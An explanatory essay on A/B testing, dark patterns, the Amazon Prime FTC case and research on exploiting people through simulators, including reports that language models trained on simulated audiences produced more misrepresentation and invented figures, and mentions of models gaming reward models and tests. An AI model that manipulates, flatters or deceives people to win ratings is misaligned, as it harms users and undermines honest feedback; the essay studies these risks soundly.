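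A company can therefore profit from A/B tests while learning almost nothing about any particular change. The winner's curse limits what people can learn from a result much more than it limits how far a metric can rise. If a thousand slightly misleading buttons each have a small positive effect, a programme that adopts whatever looks good will adopt many of them, and nobody at the company will know which ones worked or why.

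### What headlines revealed about readers

Weak tests can also be informative when they vary the same feature. Upworthy, a media company famous for testing its headlines, gave researchers the records of 32,487 experiments it ran over more than two years. The archive shows what a company could learn about its readers from its own past tests.

One team used 22,743 of the tests to study emotional words. Negative words in a headline made people more likely to click, and positive words less likely. Another team compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative emotion words attracted clicks. Longer headlines got more clicks too, as did those with words such as "I", "she" or "they", but headlines with "we" got fewer.

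A single headline test would be a poor way to discover this, because two headlines usually differ in many ways and chance affects the result. Averaging 22,743 equally informative tests would reduce the noise by a factor of about 150, for example from 20% in a single test to about 0.13%. Differences between the headlines that are unrelated to emotion also tend to cancel out.

The archive has a fault affecting tests between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, about 22% of the total. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, explains that an outside scholar noticed some experiments in which one version had far more views than another.

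The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It probably showed everyone the same stored version until that copy expired, then did the same with the next, rather than giving each visitor a random version. One headline might then have been shown in the evening and another in the morning, so a difference in clicks could have come from the time of day.

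Matias and colleagues marked the doubtful tests and alerted the seven teams that had published causal research using the archive. All seven repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of their findings changed materially. The results on negative words were nearly identical, so the direction of that effect is fairly secure, at least for Upworthy's readers.

Clicks alone can't show whether choosing a negative headline was an error, because readers clicked before reading the article. The competing headlines introduced the same story, so the extra clicks can't have come from a better article. But a negative headline may have described a grim story more accurately and helped interested readers find it, or it may have made an ordinary story sound alarming. To distinguish these, researchers would need to know whether readers thought the article was worth their time.

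### A better product, or better exploitation?

The same ambiguity affects nearly all A/B testing data, and one change can make a page both clearer and more manipulative. The metric can also rise when people's behaviour hasn't changed. Azevedo and colleagues give the example of a change that makes a website slower, and therefore worse, but makes clicks easier for the software to record, so users seem more engaged.

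Long-term behaviour should be a better guide, since people who feel cheated may stop coming back. Azevedo and colleagues estimated tail exponents of about 4 for two metrics of long-term engagement at Bing, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 for the short-term metrics. The largest short-term gains might therefore not carry over to the long term, as would happen if they came from exploitation. But honest improvements could produce the same pattern, because people's long-term habits are hard to change.

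The long-term metrics were also noisy. For one of them, the average error in a test was as large as the spread of all the measured effects, so chance could account for nearly all of that spread. Bing's engineers consider the long-term metrics more important than the success rate, but they base most decisions on short-term metrics because tests rarely detect a change in the long-term ones.

Kohavi and colleagues had a similar problem in their eight replications. Even with millions of users, they couldn't measure effects on revenue or completed purchases precisely enough in a reasonable time, so they had to use clicks and items added to shopping baskets. These measures are further from what the websites' owners care about, and probably further from what helps the customer.

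Bing would need about 30 times as many users, or nearly 600 million per test, to measure that noisy long-term metric as precisely as the success rate. If a misleading change raised the success rate by 0.1% and lowered long-term engagement by 0.1%, the gain in an average Bing test would be more than three times the typical error and would look like a clear success. The loss would be about two-thirds of the typical error, too small to distinguish from chance.

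## Does repeated testing produce dark patterns, and do people learn to resist them?

If a company keeps every change that raises a short-term metric and can't detect long-term losses, some of the changes it keeps will probably be dark patterns. A dark pattern is a design that benefits a service by leading users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a countdown timer for an offer that doesn't expire. Dark patterns are common, and experiments show that they work, but there is much less evidence that testing causes them.

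### Three older practices

Dark patterns have roots in retail, psychology and the culture of internet start-ups.

Shops were deceiving customers long before the web, for example by announcing closing-down sales when they had no plans to close.

In the 1970s, psychologists began to catalogue predictable mistakes in people's decisions. In one experiment, people wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for a bottle of wine, and then named the most they would pay. The maximum varied about threefold with this arbitrary number. Reformers wanted governments and employers to use such findings to "nudge" people towards better choices. Defaults seemed especially powerful. In one comparison of organ donation, the consent rate was 12% in Germany, where people had to opt in, and 99.98% in Austria, where they were counted as consenting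 unless they opted out. Shops can use the same effect to sell insurance by adding it to the customer's basket by default.

The third source is growth hacking, which means using design and software tricks to gain users quickly. In 1996 the email service Hotmail began adding an advertisement for itself to every message its users sent. Later start-ups went further, filling new rental sites with fake listings or emailing users' contacts without the users realising.

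A/B testing made these ideas much more precise. A designer might expect from psychology that a deadline will hurry people, but not know whether a fake timer should start at five minutes or fifteen. A website with enough visitors can test both. A designer who left Google in 2009 complained that one team couldn't choose between two blues, so it was testing 41 shades.

On this account, someone chooses a dark pattern and uses testing to perfect it, but a team could also end up with one that nobody chose.

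### How a team can get there by accident

Suppose a search engine marks its advertisements with the word "Sponsored", and a designer tries a label 5% smaller because it looks neater. A few more people mistake ads for ordinary results, so clicks on ads rise by 0.3% and the team keeps the change. After twenty such changes, the label is 36% of its original size and clicks have risen by about 6%, even though nobody proposed hiding the label.

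Testing can also lead a team to reject a more honest design. Suppose 1,000 people a day sign up for a subscription, 100 of them without realising it. A clearer page prevents 80 of the accidental sign-ups and persuades 30 more people who want the service. Sign-ups fall to 950, so the test shows a 5% loss and the team goes back to the confusing page.

Neither team has to understand why one version won. This is the same process that rewarded the programming model for passing simple tests, except that a person approves each step and could ask where the extra clicks came from. In January 2020 Google made its ads harder to tell apart from search results, then reversed the change after complaints. Repeated testing could produce a design like that, but this example doesn't show that it did.

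### How common are dark patterns?

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) is the largest early count of dark patterns. The researchers' software visited 11,286 English-language shopping websites, put products in the basket and tried to reach the checkout. It collected about 13 million pieces of text and grouped similar ones, and the researchers then searched the groups for dark patterns.

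They found 1,818 examples on 1,254 websites, or 11.1% of the total. The most common types were:

| Dark pattern | Websites |
|---|---|
| Message that stock is low | 581 |
| Countdown timer | 361 |
| Message about what other customers are doing | 264 |
| Wording that shames people for declining | 164 |
| Message that a deal will end soon, with no deadline given | 84 |

The true share must have been higher, because the software could read only text and checked only a few product pages per site. It would have missed, for example, a small grey "decline" link beside a large orange button.

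Not every item in the table is a lie, since a shop may really have three pairs of shoes left. Mathur and colleagues looked for outright deception by revisiting websites every four hours for five days and reading the code behind some of the messages. They found 234 deceptive examples on 183 websites. Some sites used a random number generator to decide how many people were "currently viewing" a product, and sixteen lowered their stated stock on a fixed schedule.

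Later counts are much higher. *Mobilizing Research and Regulatory Action on Dark Patterns and Deceptive Design Practices* quotes a 2022 report for the European Commission that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. That report covered only the most popular services and wasn't limited to text on shopping pages, so the difference between 11% and 97% isn't evidence of an increase.

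### How well do they work?

The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns in experiments published in 2021. In the first, they offered nearly 2,000 American adults an identity-theft protection plan and led them to believe they would eventually have to pay for it. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, including an "accept" button marked as recommended and extra screens for people who tried to decline. The third group also had to sit through pages of warnings before they could decline.

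The plan's acceptance rate was 11.3% with no dark patterns, 25.8% with mild ones and 41.9% with aggressive ones. People with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild ones. The plan's price made hardly any difference, which suggests that many of those who accepted were not considering whether it was worth the money.

The aggressive version made people noticeably angrier, but the mild version, which more than doubled sign-ups, didn't. A company that looked only at sign-ups would choose the aggressive version, while one that also tracked complaints might well choose the mild one. Tracking complaints therefore protects people from tricks they notice, but not from subtler ones.

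In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tricks separately. Hiding information, asking confusing questions and obstructing people who wanted to decline worked especially well. Telling people to act immediately didn't make them more likely to buy. Countdown timers, which also press people to act quickly, were the second most common dark pattern on shopping websites, so many shops may be using a trick that does little for them. If they had tested their timers carefully, more of them would probably have noticed.

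These effects are much larger than the changes of less than 1% typical in A/B tests, partly because the experiment compared a plain offer with one that used several tricks at once. An established website usually tests one small change to a page it has already optimised for years.

### Do companies that test more use more dark patterns?

Nobody seems to have measured both testing and dark patterns across a large group of companies. The nearest evidence comes from Mathur and colleagues, who found dark patterns more often on popular websites, with a correlation of −0.62 between popularity rank (1 is the most popular) and dark patterns. That figure must describe groups of similarly ranked websites, because a yes-or-no feature found on only 11% of sites can't correlate that strongly with rank. For any single site, popularity is a much weaker predictor of dark patterns.

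Popular websites can run more informative tests because they have more visitors. But they also have more designers, bigger marketing budgets and more to gain from each dark pattern, so the correlation between popularity and dark patterns would probably exist even without A/B testing. Causation could also run the other way if dark patterns help websites grow.

Many shops get their dark patterns from outside suppliers. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 suppliers of messages such as "Jane from Washington just bought this". They found these suppliers' code on 1,066 of the shopping websites, although that doesn't prove each shop was showing such messages. One supplier's web page, called "Fake it till you make it", explained how its product could invent orders. Of the 17 websites with fake stock levels, eight used ready-made software to generate them.

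A shop that installs such software can have dark patterns on its first day, before it has tested anything. The supplier may have tested them on other shops' customers, in which case a small shop can exploit visitors using feedback it never collected. Or the supplier may have copied an old sales trick, and the finished message looks the same either way.

A better study would follow the same companies before and after they started A/B testing, and check whether dark patterns increased more than at similar companies that hadn't started. It would also need records of the designs that lost. If companies had tested equal numbers of honest and misleading designs and kept mostly the misleading ones, the case that testing produces dark patterns would be much stronger.

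### What happened inside Amazon

Internal records can show how a company chose between designs. The best-known ones come from a lawsuit by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over Amazon Prime, a subscription for fast delivery and video. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon enrolled millions of people who didn't realise they were subscribing.

Shoppers who weren't Amazon Prime members had to get past an offer to join before they could pay. A prominent orange button, with text such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", enrolled them, while the link for declining was much less conspicuous. According to the FTC, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to sign up (summarized by the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *FTC Alleges Amazon Prime Subscription and Cancellation Screens Violate Federal Law*). Amazon internally called the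 cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

According to the FTC, Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by the number of subscribers. One employee complained to an executive that colleagues celebrated when someone changed the colour of a headline, while "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for". At a meeting in June 2019, an executive allegedly told staff not to fix accidental enrolment unless they could keep subscriber numbers up. An internal memo rejected "clarifying" the sign-up process because of the "shock" to the business.

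Amazon executives allegedly approved changes that made Prime enrolment clearer, then reversed them when enrolment fell, according to Gizmodo's account of the FTC's case, *The Trump Admin Is Suing Amazon for Tricking People Into Prime Subscriptions*. The complaint dates a decision to reverse such changes to December 2020. This closely resembles the imaginary company that lost 5% of its sign-ups, except that Amazon's executives allegedly knew why the number had dropped. Employees called accidental enrolment an "unspoken cancer", according to the FTC's trial brief, as summarised in MLex's *US FTC files trial brief in 'dark patterns' case against Amazon* (2025).

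These are the FTC's allegations, and it chose which documents to quote. The court's *Order* (2025) decided only some of the dispute, granting part of the FTC's request for judgment before trial and rejecting Amazon's requests. The judge found that Amazon had broken the law by collecting people's billing details before disclosing Prime's terms, as MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025) reports. The two sides settled later that month. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to about 35 million customers, according to Fortune (2025). It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it has to provide a clear button for declining Prime and a cancellation process similar to the sign-up process, as the law firm Willkie (2025) explains.

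If the allegations are accurate, the case is good evidence that judging a team by one number can keep a misleading design in use after employees have objected to it, but much weaker evidence that testing created the design. A designer can think of a big orange button and a small link without running any experiments, and the FTC says that Amazon deliberately built the cancellation process to deter people. The claim that repeated testing produces new dark patterns therefore still rests mostly on plausibility.

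### How Google measured what users learn

A trick that works at first may stop working once people have seen it many times. Google's search advertising team studied this kind of learning by measuring whether bad ads made people less willing to click on ads in general ("ads blindness") and whether good ads made them more willing ("ads sightedness").

An ordinary A/B test can't easily answer this. If a group that sees more ads is clicking differently after two months, the cause could be the ads on the page that day or what people have learned from earlier ones. The method that Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe separates the two:

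1. For about three months, one group of users sees the usual ads and another sees a different selection.
2. Then both groups see the same ads.
3. If the groups still click at different rates, the difference comes from what they experienced in the first stage.

The drawback is that the result comes only at the end. To watch the learning as it happened, the team added a third group with new members every day. These people saw the different ads for only one day and had almost always seen the usual ads before that. The team compared them with people who had seen the different ads for weeks. Both groups were looking at the same kind of page, so the comparison showed how much those weeks had changed people.

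Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. People's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level and then stayed there, roughly following the curve

$$\text{change after } t \text{ days} = L\,(1-e^{-kt})$$

where L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning. The speed was about the same for all ten.

A short test can miss most of this learning. In a made-up example, half of the learning happens in the first 30 days, so k is about 0.023 per day. A new design raises clicks by 3% immediately, but people eventually learn to click 5% less. Averaged over a two-week test, users have done only about 15% of the learning, so the test shows a gain of about 2.3%. If the company launches the design, clicks eventually fall to 2% below their original level.

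Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the direction of learning depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. They measured quality by how relevant an ad was and how good the page behind it was. Their method tracked cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. The researchers replied that if this had produced the measured learning, ad quality would be unlikely to predict it so well.

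As a result, Google changed its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, although a short test would have favoured more ads. The researchers say the cut was good for both users and the business.

Other services have studied the same conflict. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to track how members' behaviour changed under different amounts of advertising. In a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, people listened for fewer hours the more ads they heard.

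This is strong evidence that people adapt to poor quality, but irrelevant ads are easy to learn about because someone who clicks on one sees a useless page and is a little less likely to click next time. Hohnhold and colleagues found that interface changes were much harder to model than ad changes, and most dark patterns are interface changes.

### Phishing training

Phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, are a harder test. Many employers send fake ones to their staff and show a short lesson to anyone who falls for them. If people could easily learn to resist deception in general, this training should help a lot.

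In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported an eight-month randomised trial that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees who got training fell for the emails less often than those who didn't, but the difference was under 2 percentage points. Most people spent very little time on the training page. Having recently completed the employer's annual security course made no significant difference.

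The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about updating a password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. In the first month about one employee in ten clicked on a bad link, but by the eighth month more than half had clicked on at least one. A series of different tricks can eventually fool most people, even if each trick fails on a large majority of them.

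A second trial reported that year, by Andrew Rozema and James Davis, covered about 12,500 employees of a US financial technology company. Training had no significant effect on how often people clicked or how often they reported the emails. An earlier 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, led by Daniele Lain at ETH Zurich, found that showing a lesson to people who had failed a test made them more likely to fail again. It also found that reports from employees could help a company detect a new phishing campaign quickly, so a few alert people may be able to protect the rest.

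People learn to ignore bad ads but not to spot phishing, probably because they get such different practice with each. Searchers see ads every day, find out at once whether a click was worthwhile, and lose little by ignoring all of them. Phishing emails are rarer and vary more, and an employee can't avoid them by ignoring every message about vacation policy. The phishing trials also measured the effect of lessons, not of losing money to a real fraud, which people might remember for longer.

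Most dark patterns fall somewhere in between. A shopper who reloads the page and sees the countdown start again learns that the deadline was fake, but a subscriber who never reads a bank statement may not notice an unwanted charge for years.

### When tricks wear out

Adaptation doesn't necessarily reduce total exploitation, because a company can keep replacing the tricks that people have learned to resist. Suppose a team introduces one new trick a month. Each raises clicks by 1% at first, and the effect halves every three months as people get used to it. After a year, the first trick has almost no effect, but clicks are about 4.5% higher than they would be without the tricks. If the team continues, the gain levels off at just under 5%. The team believes it has gained 12% in the first year because each test is too short to detect the decline.

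Under these conditions, the number of feedback rounds matters more than it would if the weakness were permanent. A company that stops testing loses its advantage within a year or so, while one that tests twice as often has twice as many fresh tricks in use. Old tricks also stay profitable with new users, who haven't seen them.

The result could be worse for the company if people learn to distrust the whole website and not just the individual trick. Someone who has seen three fake timers may ignore the fourth even when the deadline is real. This distrust also hurts honest shops by making their real deadlines less believable. A company that checks only its own figures won't see this harm.

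### Can long-term metrics fix this?

One remedy is to keep a holdout group of users who get none of the new changes. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook and similar platforms use such groups to measure the combined effect of many tests over a long period. In the example of the monthly tricks, comparing everyone else with the holdout group would show a gain of 4.5% instead of 12%. The company would know that something was wrong but might not know what, because the winner's curse also makes individual tests add up to more than the real total, even if every change is honest and permanent.

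Another approach, used by Google, is to run long studies to learn which short-term measurements predict long-term behaviour, so that the team can use those measurements in everyday tests. But each long study took months and produced a single data point, so Google had very little data for its predictions. A prediction based on past changes to ads may also fail for a new kind of trick, especially one that a team found by optimising against the prediction.

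A more basic problem with long-term metrics is that people can keep using a service that treats them badly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave Facebook users a browser extension that hid 82% of their ads, and their time on the platform rose by only 6%. That may mean people don't mind the ads much, and the same experiment suggests targeted ads match their interests. But if people do mind the ads and have no alternative to Facebook, their time on it will barely reflect that.

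For a subscription, long-term metrics can even improve when customers are treated worse. Someone who doesn't know they are paying for Prime, or who gives up on the third page of the cancellation process, stays subscribed and looks like a loyal customer. A company that replaced sign-ups with retention as its main metric would still have no reason to fix either problem, and would have a new reason to make cancelling harder.

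A company would learn more by asking people whether they got what they thought they were choosing. It could contact a random sample of new subscribers a month later, ask whether they knew they had subscribed, and subtract the estimated number who didn't from the total. The clearer page in the earlier example would then win, with 930 intended sign-ups a day against 900. This works only when people can recognise the mistake once someone points it out, which is true of an unwanted subscription but often not of bad medical advice.

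According to the FTC, Amazon surveyed people who cancelled Prime in early 2019, and some said they had never meant to join. In September 2020 it estimated how many subscribers were unaware of their subscription. Three months later, executives allegedly reversed the changes that would have helped. The figures from the survey and the estimate are blacked out in the public version of the complaint.

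## Can a system exploit people it has never been tested on?

A machine-learning system may have information about human weaknesses before anyone gives it feedback. It may have learned about them from text written by and about people, or it may be able to query a model of people without limit. Both possibilities are a serious problem for the idea that few feedback rounds mean little exploitation.

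### Searching against a simulator

The second route has three steps:

1. Researchers record how some people respond to various inputs and fit a simulator, meaning a model that predicts those responses.
2. A search program tries thousands or millions of inputs on the simulator and keeps the ones that get the response it wants.
3. The researchers show the best inputs to real people, who needn't be the people from step 1.

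A reward model is a simulator of this kind, since it predicts ratings. The chatbots that picked, from a dozen replies, the one predicted to change opinions most also used such a simulator. Step 2 takes no human time and adds no information about people.

The result works on people only if the simulator makes the same mistakes they do. A simulator that detects every bad argument can't help find the ones that convince people. The simulator must also make those mistakes on the strange inputs that a search finds, which may look nothing like its training data. And the new people must share the weaknesses of the people who supplied the data.

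A rough calculation shows how much depends on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose its predictions for a set of messages have a correlation of ρ with people's real responses, and both follow bell curves. If the system picks the message with the highest prediction, then on average

$$\text{real gain} = \rho \times \text{predicted gain}$$

with both gains in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.85, the best of 1,000 messages is really about 2.75σ above average. That is as good as testing 200 messages on people with perfect accuracy, and nobody had to test anything. With ρ = 0.2, a search through a million messages gains only 0.97σ, which is less than a developer would get by testing four messages on people.

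The formula assumes that the correlation holds among the most extreme messages. It often won't, because an intensive search also finds the simulator's mistakes, just as a policy finds the mistakes of a frozen reward model.

### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, carried out all three steps with three simple games. They fitted a small neural network to the choices of people who had played an ordinary version of each game. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train an "adversary" against it, because training on people directly would have been far too slow. Finally, the adversary played against new people recruited online.

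| Game | People used to fit the simulator | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than random repayments did |

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw a smiley face if their choice was rewarded. The adversary decided in advance which squares would carry a reward on each turn, aiming to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't give the target more. It mostly placed the target's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

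The go/no-go game had 350 turns. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare ones towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake.

In the trust game, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could give some of it to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount given, and the adversary chose how much to return. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, reduced the gap in earnings when it played against 155 other people. The method can therefore steer people towards fair outcomes as well as unfair ones.

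The go/no-go result is the clearest evidence of exploitation without feedback, because that adversary had no information about how the new people responded. The adversary caused about 23% more errors, in a task that gave it very little to manipulate. In the other two games, the adversary reacted to each person's choices as it played, so it also gained information about them.

Most of the effect in the first game carried over from the simulator to people. The simulator chose the target square 76.4% of the time and people 70%, so the shift away from 50% was about three-quarters as large in people. But the simulator had to be a model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm reached about 73% against that algorithm but only 58% against the simulated humans.

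None of this took much data. The 232 people in the trust game together made about 2,320 investment decisions, and the network that imitated them had only three internal units, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues. The researchers kept their networks small partly to avoid badly wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. They suggest that if an adversary failed on people, researchers could add the new data to the simulator, train again and repeat, and they conjecture that this would often succeed. Extra feedback rounds would then correct the simulator's errors about people and make the manipulation more effective.

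Other researchers have used a similar approach on a more realistic task. They modelled how people combine an AI's recommendations with its explanations, then altered the explanations to push people towards decisions the researchers had chosen. People's decisions shifted as intended, and many people noticed nothing odd about the explanations.

### Images made to fool networks

Sometimes a system doesn't need a simulator of people to exploit them. Small changes to the pixels of a photo can easily make an image-recognition network mistake a cat for a dog. The same changes often fool other networks, especially if the attacker optimises them against several networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes also fool people.

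Researchers altered photos to mislead ten neural networks and showed them to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each. As a control, they added the same alterations upside down, which kept the amount of distortion the same but hardly affected the networks. People made more mistakes when the alterations were upright, by between 4 and 9 percentage points in a later analysis of the same data. In another test, people had to label a photo of something else, such as an aeroplane, as a cat or a dog. They tended to choose the animal the alteration was aimed at, though the effect was clear only when they answered quickly.

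Adversarial images can influence people even without a time limit on viewing. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a photo for as long as they liked and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In each of three experiments with almost 400 people, choices agreed with the networks' around 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance.

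In one of these experiments, with the smallest alterations (2 brightness levels out of 255), people made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network not used to create the images made it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny, two points above chance, and it appeared only because the question forced them to choose between two almost identical pictures. People made few errors when they were asked to say what was in a photo.

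Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, questioned earlier claims that people and networks agree about such images. They found that agreement was weak, varied a lot between people and images, and fell nearly to chance once they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answers on offer. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler images and better controls, so their effect is probably real, but both papers suggest that people share only a small part of the networks' weaknesses.

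Still, the networks had learned only to label photos, without any examples of human mistakes, and nobody tested the alterations on people while creating them. A model of the world can contain a little information about the errors of others who learned from the same world, and for these images that information was enough to change a few percent of people's choices.

### Winning over simulated audiences

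Language models contain much more information about people than image networks do, so they can simulate an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 real products, candidates or news stories, the model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated all of these people from short profiles, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

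The models then trained on the winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, they also learned to predict what the simulated people said about each version. By my count, each task supplied about 20,000 simulated choices and no human ones. A training run took one or two hours on a single processor.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model. "Invented figures" are numbers that weren't in the source material.

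| Task | Model | Win rate | Harmful outputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures: 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures: 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures: 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures: 7.8% → 5.5% |

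Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay faithful to the source. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description.

The paper's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure reflects a win rate of 56.3% rather than actual sales, and the rise in deceptive marketing is from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The largest rise, in Qwen's social media posts, is more impressive. The number of posts with invented figures went from about 17 to about 49.

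All the win rates in the table come from simulated people, and another model, GPT-4o, judged which outputs were harmful. For each type of harm, El and Zou compared GPT-4o's judgments with human labels on 20 examples, and the two mostly agreed. But when only 1% or 2% of outputs are harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate could badly distort the results, and 20 examples are too few to detect it.

Changing the audience also changed the harms. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, location and income instead of by life story, the models won just as convincingly. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but invented figures in campaign statements became neither more nor less common on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly. Harm increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm with the life-story audience, and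 in 13 with the demographic one.

Real people judged only Llama's sales pitches. Thirty-eight people compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time. Other tests would probably not match this closely, since chance alone could move the human figure by a few points. But the result suggests that a model can learn to appeal to real people without any feedback from them.

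The six-point preference doesn't show that deception made the pitches more appealing. Only about 0.3% more of the pitches were misleading after training, far too few to account for the preference. Something else must explain most of it, perhaps a livelier style. El and Zou also point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, so training on real feedback might produce less misconduct.

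Their result goes further than the experiment in which chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users, because those chatbots never interacted with real people. Neither experiment shows how often deception that works on simulated people also works on real ones.

### How well do simulated people predict real ones?

The answer depends heavily on what simulators have to predict. El and Zou cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 effects the experiments measured. A simulator that could rank variants of a message that well would be a powerful tool for exploitation. But researchers had written the messages and questions in those experiments for other purposes, rather than searching for whatever scored highest with GPT-4.

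Research from 2026 gives less support for replacing people with models. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that simulations may get the direction of an effect right but not its strength. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that a simulation can match average results while misrepresenting particular groups or making people too similar. Language models also often fail to reproduce human patterns in surveys, conversations and economic choices, according to *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026).

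*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators on a benchmark for AI agents. The simulated users were easier to deal with, so agents succeeded more often with them. Their feedback was also uniformly positive, while real users complained when they had reason to. If a simulator like this approves of nearly everything, a system searching for tricks can't use its ratings to learn which ones work.

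Simulators can also answer correctly where people would get things wrong, a known fault that the review of writing-style research calls "hyper accuracy". A system that searched against such a simulator would miss some of the human errors that matter most for exploitation.

Real data about people seems to help in simulating them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulations matched how people changed their minds only if the simulations started from realistic opinions. The further the starting opinions were from a real person's, the worse the match. Adding demographic details and personality traits made no significant difference. A company that knows what its users think could therefore build a better simulator than an outsider could, even if it has never tested a persuasive message on them.

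Researchers are working on better simulators of people for good reasons, such as making studies cheaper and safer. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) presents a platform for rerunning published human studies with simulated participants, which makes it easier to find where the simulations fail. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) builds a simulated listener whose beliefs change after each message, and evaluates it by how closely it follows real people from turn to turn. This is meant to make it safer to optimise persuasive systems, but a more realistic listener is also more useful to someone who wants to find out what fools people.

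### Does training on human text make exploitation easier?

A language model may not need a separate simulator, because it has already learned from a large amount of human writing. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the model safer or more dangerous to train on human ratings.

Optimists contrast language models with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The robot learned from scratch, so its training could favour any movement that looked right on camera. A language model already knows what people usually mean by a request before anyone rates it. Feedback only has to bring out behaviour that the model has seen many times, and a KL penalty keeps it close to where it started. Bribing or threatening the rater would be a large departure, and models don't seem to do it, even though they can explain how bribery works. Optimists therefore distinguish between being able to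 describe a trick and using it to get a better rating.

Pessimists reply that a model also learns from the same text how to exploit raters. Bribes and threats are a bad test because they wouldn't work on raters, who know that a chatbot can't pay or hurt them. The tricks to worry about are more ordinary, such as repeating a popular falsehood, inventing a citation nobody will check or recommending something with hidden long-term drawbacks. Human writing contains plenty of these tricks, so staying close to it doesn't rule them out.

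The formula for KL divergence supports part of each argument. Suppose training makes some behaviour appear in half of a model's answers. If the behaviour appeared in one in a million answers before, the change adds about 6.2 nats of KL divergence. If it appeared in 30% of answers, the change adds only 0.09 nats. A KL penalty can therefore do a lot to stop a bizarre exploit that almost never occurs in human text, but hardly anything to stop flattery, which is already common. The penalty is just as small for making a common good habit more common, as the optimists argue.

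The two sides also disagree about what the evidence shows. Optimists can point out that people liked the summaries in the 2020 Reddit experiment better after a little training and worse after a lot, as you would expect if staying near the original model is safe. Pessimists object that the experiment measured quality by human ratings, so errors the raters missed couldn't show up. To settle the question, researchers need to judge answers by a better standard than the ratings used in training, as Wen and colleagues did when they gave hurried readers questions with known answers.

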